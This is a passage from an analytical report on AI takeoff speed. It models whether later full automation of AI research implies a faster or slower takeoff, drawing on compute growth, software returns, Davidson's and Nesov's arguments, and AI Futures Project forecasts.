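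If full automation requires 1e28, the same arithmetic gives only 100,000 copies. If a fifth of them worked on software, there would be about as many AI researchers as human ones. This fits Davidson's warning that below 1e28 there may be too few copies to speed up research much. That warning matters little now, because GPT-6 Astra's training run has already passed 1e28 in effective compute and full automation has not arrived.

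Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers of the AI Futures Model, suspects that a late takeoff would be extremely fast, though he wants to think about it more. He reasons that a vast amount of compute would have piled up by then, and that the first methods to reach the threshold would probably waste a lot of compute, leaving large improvements for AI researchers to find.

How much AI compute accumulates depends on how long chip production keeps growing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by December 2027. Ten more years at that pace would multiply the stock about 3,300-fold. If growth slowed at once to a doubling every three years, the stock would grow only tenfold over the same period.

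The extra copies may also speed up research less than their number suggests. If λ is 0.3, 300 times as many AI researchers make research only 5.5 times as fast. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research and development. A world with trillions of AI researchers would run into those limits sooner than one with millions.

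A late world might also use much of its spare compute before AI research is fully automated. Companies could run a weaker model for longer on each task instead of waiting for a stronger one. In an example from Davidson's report, a developer stops at a training run of 1e34 FLOP and runs that model on enough compute for 100 billion copies of the 1e36 FLOP model. It might do only as much work as 1 billion copies of the larger model. Full automation would come sooner, but it would start with far fewer than ten trillion effective workers.

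*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives a smaller example of the same trade-off. A company might get the equivalent of 10 AI researchers in 2029 by paying a thousand times more in running costs, instead of getting 10,000 in 2030. The first AI researchers would then have less effect when they arrived.

Having fewer chips in the world when full automation arrives early is also less of a handicap if the leading developer still uses only a small share of the world's chips and can quickly add more.

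### Harder ideas and less room to improve

In the table's late world, software is already 100 times better than in the early one. The exponent β determines how much that slows research. The same research effort produces about a third as much growth in the late world if β is 0.25, and a hundredth as much if β is 1. Davidson lists this increase in difficulty as one reason software progress might not explode even after full automation.

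Late arrival may also leave less room for software to improve, though this depends on why the compute requirement was high. Suppose the best possible software is a fixed factor better than the software of 2020, say a billion times. If full automation arrives late, more of that improvement has already happened, so takeoff starts closer to the limit.

But suppose the limit is instead a minimum amount of physical compute for training AI of a given ability, as Forethought does when it compares training runs with a human lifetime of learning. The late world uses 1,000 times as much physical compute to reach the same ability, so it starts 3 OOMs further from the limit. A high requirement therefore leaves more room for improvement if the cause is that the algorithms of 2020 were very inefficient, but not if the work is inherently difficult. This extra room is Kokotajlo's second reason for expecting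 a fast late takeoff.

### Slower growth in chips

When the supply of chips determines takeoff speed, the stock's growth rate matters more than its size. A huge stock that doubles every three years would close the remaining gap more slowly than a small one that triples every year.

In Davidson's simulations, chips improve faster as full automation approaches, because AI helps to design them. In the median case, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 3.1 years a decade before full automation. Two years before, the doubling time is 1.2 years, and one year before, it is about four months. If the gap is wide, AI also has longer to improve chips and factories before takeoff ends. But Davidson cautions that hardware progress may have become much harder by then, and that companies may be slow to use AI in chip production.

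Vladimir Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) makes a detailed case for slow growth. He expects AI to automate the building of new models between 2028 and 2032. A language model can reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person, but he thinks it gains deep new skills only through its successor's training, which takes weeks or months. People aren't the main bottleneck in that cycle, so replacing them doesn't speed it up much.

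More compute would speed it up, but Nesov expects compute to grow more slowly from 2028 and much more slowly from about 2032. By then, companies will be retiring old chips nearly as fast as they add new ones. The next large increase has to wait for robots:

1. AI makes robots useful for most physical work within two or three years, by 2030 to 2034.
2. Manufacturers spend another three to five years converting factories to produce them. By 2034 to 2039, robots can support as much chip production as human industry does.
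3. If the robot industry then doubles every year, it can produce a thousand times as much compute by 2044 to 2050.

Nesov argues that at that point, the cycle of building new models runs a thousand times faster. AI can then do centuries of research in months, and it finds the new algorithms that set off a software explosion. The two decades are an upper limit, because someone could discover such algorithms at any time. He gives a 50% chance that takeoff happens by 2032, before the slowdown.

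Readers disputed the slowdown. One replied that chip makers would build more factory space and newer chips would be faster. Nesov answered that transistors are no longer shrinking much and each new generation of chips needs more time on the scarce lithography machines that print the circuits. Another reader expected investors to fund mass production of robots before AI made them profitable, shortening the timeline by a few years.

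The last stage could be slower than Nesov expects, because a thousand times as many chips wouldn't make a training run a thousand times shorter. The first stage could be much faster if he is wrong to assume that AI able to build its own successors is hardly better than people at inventing new algorithms. A reader defended a similar view by attributing more than 90% of algorithmic progress to growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues give slightly lower estimates of the share that depends on scale.

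If Nesov is right about chips, a late start means a slow takeoff. Compute will already have been growing slowly for eight years if AI doesn't learn to build models until 2040, and the expansion of robot factories will still be to come. The slowdown would also weaken Kokotajlo's argument, because chips pile up only while companies add them much faster than they retire them.

### A test for the direction of the effect

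More AI researchers speed up software progress in a late world, while harder ideas slow it down. The following test of which effect is larger is this report's own derivation, not a published result. It starts from the usual equation for software progress:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Let R be the effective compute at which AI takes over AI research. If the number of AI researchers rises with the square root of R, E is proportional to R^(1/2). If software supplies a share s of the extra OOMs in a higher requirement, A is proportional to R^s. Substituting both gives:

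initial growth rate of A = constant × R^(λ/2 − sβ)

Software progress therefore starts faster in the late world if λ/2 is larger than sβ. Since r is λ/β, the condition is

r > 2s

If software supplies 40% of the extra OOMs, r must be above 0.8. The next table assumes λ is 0.3 and shows how fast software progress starts in the 1e36 world, as a multiple of its speed in the 1e31 world.

| Returns (r) | s = 0.4 | s = 0.6 |
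|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The differences are much larger if researchers lose nothing by working in parallel. With λ at 1, r at 2 and s at 0.4, progress starts 32 times as fast in the late world.

Past trends give a rough value for s. If software improves threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, software accounts for about 40% of the growth in effective compute. If training compute grows only threefold, as it has for OpenAI's flagship models, the share is half. It would rise further if chip production slowed and software progress didn't.

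The test makes several simplifying assumptions. Training takes equally long in both worlds, companies devote the same share of their chips to research, and λ and β don't change as software improves. Better software also reduces the cost of running AI as much as the cost of training it, and research doesn't need compute for experiments. Changing the last two assumptions, or the one about running costs, changes the condition:

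| Assumption | Late world starts faster if | Threshold for r at s = 0.4 | Threshold for r at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs don't rise with R | r > s | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Running costs rise with the square root of R | r > 2s | 0.8 | 1 |
| The same, but software cuts running costs by only half as many OOMs as training costs | r > 2s/(1 − s) | 1.3 | 2 |
| Square root, and research needs experiments of a fixed size | r > 6s/(5 − 4s) | 0.7 | 1 |
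| Square root, and research needs near-frontier experiments | r > 6s | 2.4 | 3 |

The case in the first row could arise if the requirement were high because a model of the same size had to be trained for longer, for example to practise tasks that take months. All the extra compute would then go into training, and each copy would need no more compute to run. The number of copies would therefore rise in proportion to R, and takeoff would start out faster in the late world at almost any plausible value of r.

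In the third row, an algorithm that cuts training compute by a factor of 100 cuts the compute needed to run the finished model by only a factor of 10. This happens if the developer uses a tenth of the data to train a model a tenth of the size.

The last two rows give compute two-thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill did. If experiments have a fixed size, the late world's extra chips let it run 1,000 times as many as the early world, which roughly makes up for the lower weight on AI labour. If experiments have to grow with the frontier, the late world can't run any more than the early one, and because new ideas are harder to find, its takeoff is almost certainly slower.

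Estimates based on OpenAI's growth put r at about 1.3 with staff as the only input, and at 0.96 with both staff and compute. The first estimate applies to the first three rows and the second to the last two. At s = 0.4, the late world starts faster in the first, second and fourth rows, about equally fast in the third, and more slowly in the last. At s = 0.5, the two worlds also start about equally fast in the fourth row. The evidence therefore slightly favours a faster start in the late world, unless research needs near-frontier experiments.

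A faster start can noticeably shorten takeoff. In the earlier example with r at 1.25, the loop took 13 months to close a gap of 4 OOMs. If AI research became automatable only at a level 2 OOMs higher, and the remaining gap were still 4 OOMs, then with s at 0.4 the loop would start 2.3 times as fast and close the gap in less than six months. With λ at 0.3, the time would fall only from 21 months to 16.

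The test covers only the initial speed. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 1, regardless of R. If r is 0.9 and s is 0.4, for example, software progress starts faster in the late world but then slows down if the stock of chips is fixed. A wider gap or a nearer limit could also cancel out the faster start.

### Software returns affect both the date and the speed

Full automation can arrive early and be followed by a fast takeoff even among scenarios that require the same amount of compute for it. High returns to software research speed up progress while people do the research, which brings full automation forward. They also strengthen the feedback loop of AI improving AI software once AI takes over the research.

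For example, suppose two worlds both need 8 more OOMs of effective compute before AI can do AI research. In both, physical compute and research input each grow by half an OOM a year. If r is 1.25, software grows by about 0.6 OOMs a year, and AI takes over research after about seven years. If r is 0.83, software grows by about 0.4 OOMs a year, and AI takes over after almost nine years. With a fixed stock of chips, the next 4 OOMs would then take about 13 months in the first world and six years in the second. The world that automates research first has a much faster takeoff, although both worlds have the same compute requirement.

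The AI Futures Model produces this kind of correlation. In some of its simulations, better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less than about 70% as long as the last. With Eli Lifland's settings, this happens in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where AI surpasses the best human programmers in 2027.

The developers give two reasons for the correlation. Some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after AI takes over coding, so part of the correlation is a result of the model. They also assumed, as a matter of judgement, that if AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste tends to improve quickly too.

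This measure leaves out additional chips, so the number of chips available doesn't affect it. The model's correlation can therefore hold for the strength of the loop even if Kokotajlo is right that a late takeoff starts with more compute. A forecast of takeoff speed has to include both the strength of the loop and the starting compute.

The full simulations also include chips. AI Futures Project explains that growth in compute and human labour slows the further ahead the model projects. A simulation that automates coding late therefore has more compute, but it also has the disadvantage of slower compute growth.

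AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved the forecasters' median dates for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier, because of faster progress on programming tasks. Kokotajlo also adjusted his takeoff settings slightly toward a faster takeoff. Both changes fit the pattern of early arrival and fast takeoff, but he made them separately, so they don't test whether one leads to the other.

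In a later 2026 update, AI Futures Project reported that arrival dates had hardly moved, while several changes affected takeoff:

- The model now simulates the training runs that developers need before they can use new software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.
- Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, because of early results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research.
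- Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, limited the length of takeoff in most of his simulations to two, five or ten years. He did this because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips.

Halstead's limit would weaken a correlation between late arrival and slow takeoff, because it shortens the slowest takeoffs. The limit also shows how much the correlation depends on assuming that AI can't speed up chip production. If AI can expand chip production quickly, takeoff may take only a few years even with a weak software loop.

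### The trade-off at a fixed requirement

The correlation reverses when the requirement stays the same and the effective FLOP gap changes. With a narrower gap, AI reaches the 20% level later and has fewer years to help with research before full automation. The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore concludes that, for a given requirement, a faster takeoff means later full automation.

Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years in this way delays full automation by about three years, so AI reaches the 20% level about five years later than it otherwise would. People would see little effect from AI for those extra five years and would then have two fewer years to adjust.

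A developer can also reach the same requirement with different mixtures of software and spending. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats software, chip efficiency and spending as three stores of possible progress. In the model, takeoff starts when the total taken from them reaches a fixed level. If a developer reaches that level early by spending more, takeoff is faster because more software improvements remain and the developer has more chips to run AI researchers on.

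In the model's main comparison, using up the store of spending three times as fast before takeoff raises the maximum speed of takeoff from 24 to 52 OOMs a year. Without the effect on the number of AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. The author calls these figures illustrative, and they are far too high to serve as forecasts. The model assumes that 100 times as many AI researchers do 10 times as much research, and it leaves out experiments.

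A reader objected that the store of spending isn't fixed, because the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing. Spending quickly now would give unused chips less time to accumulate, so takeoff would have fewer to draw on than it would after a delay. That could reverse the result. The author agreed that the model needed correcting if possible.

The date of arrival alone is therefore weak evidence of takeoff speed. Early arrival might result from a low compute requirement, high returns to software research, heavy spending or a wide gap. The first three tend to make takeoff faster, at least in these models, but a wide gap makes it slower.

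Very late arrival could also mean either a faster or a slower takeoff. In 2023, Davidson thought that delaying full automation until 2060 would probably take both a high compute requirement and a narrow gap, because a wide gap would give AI decades to speed up research. He added that poor returns to research could also delay it that long. Takeoff would be short if a narrow gap explained the delay, but long if poor returns did.
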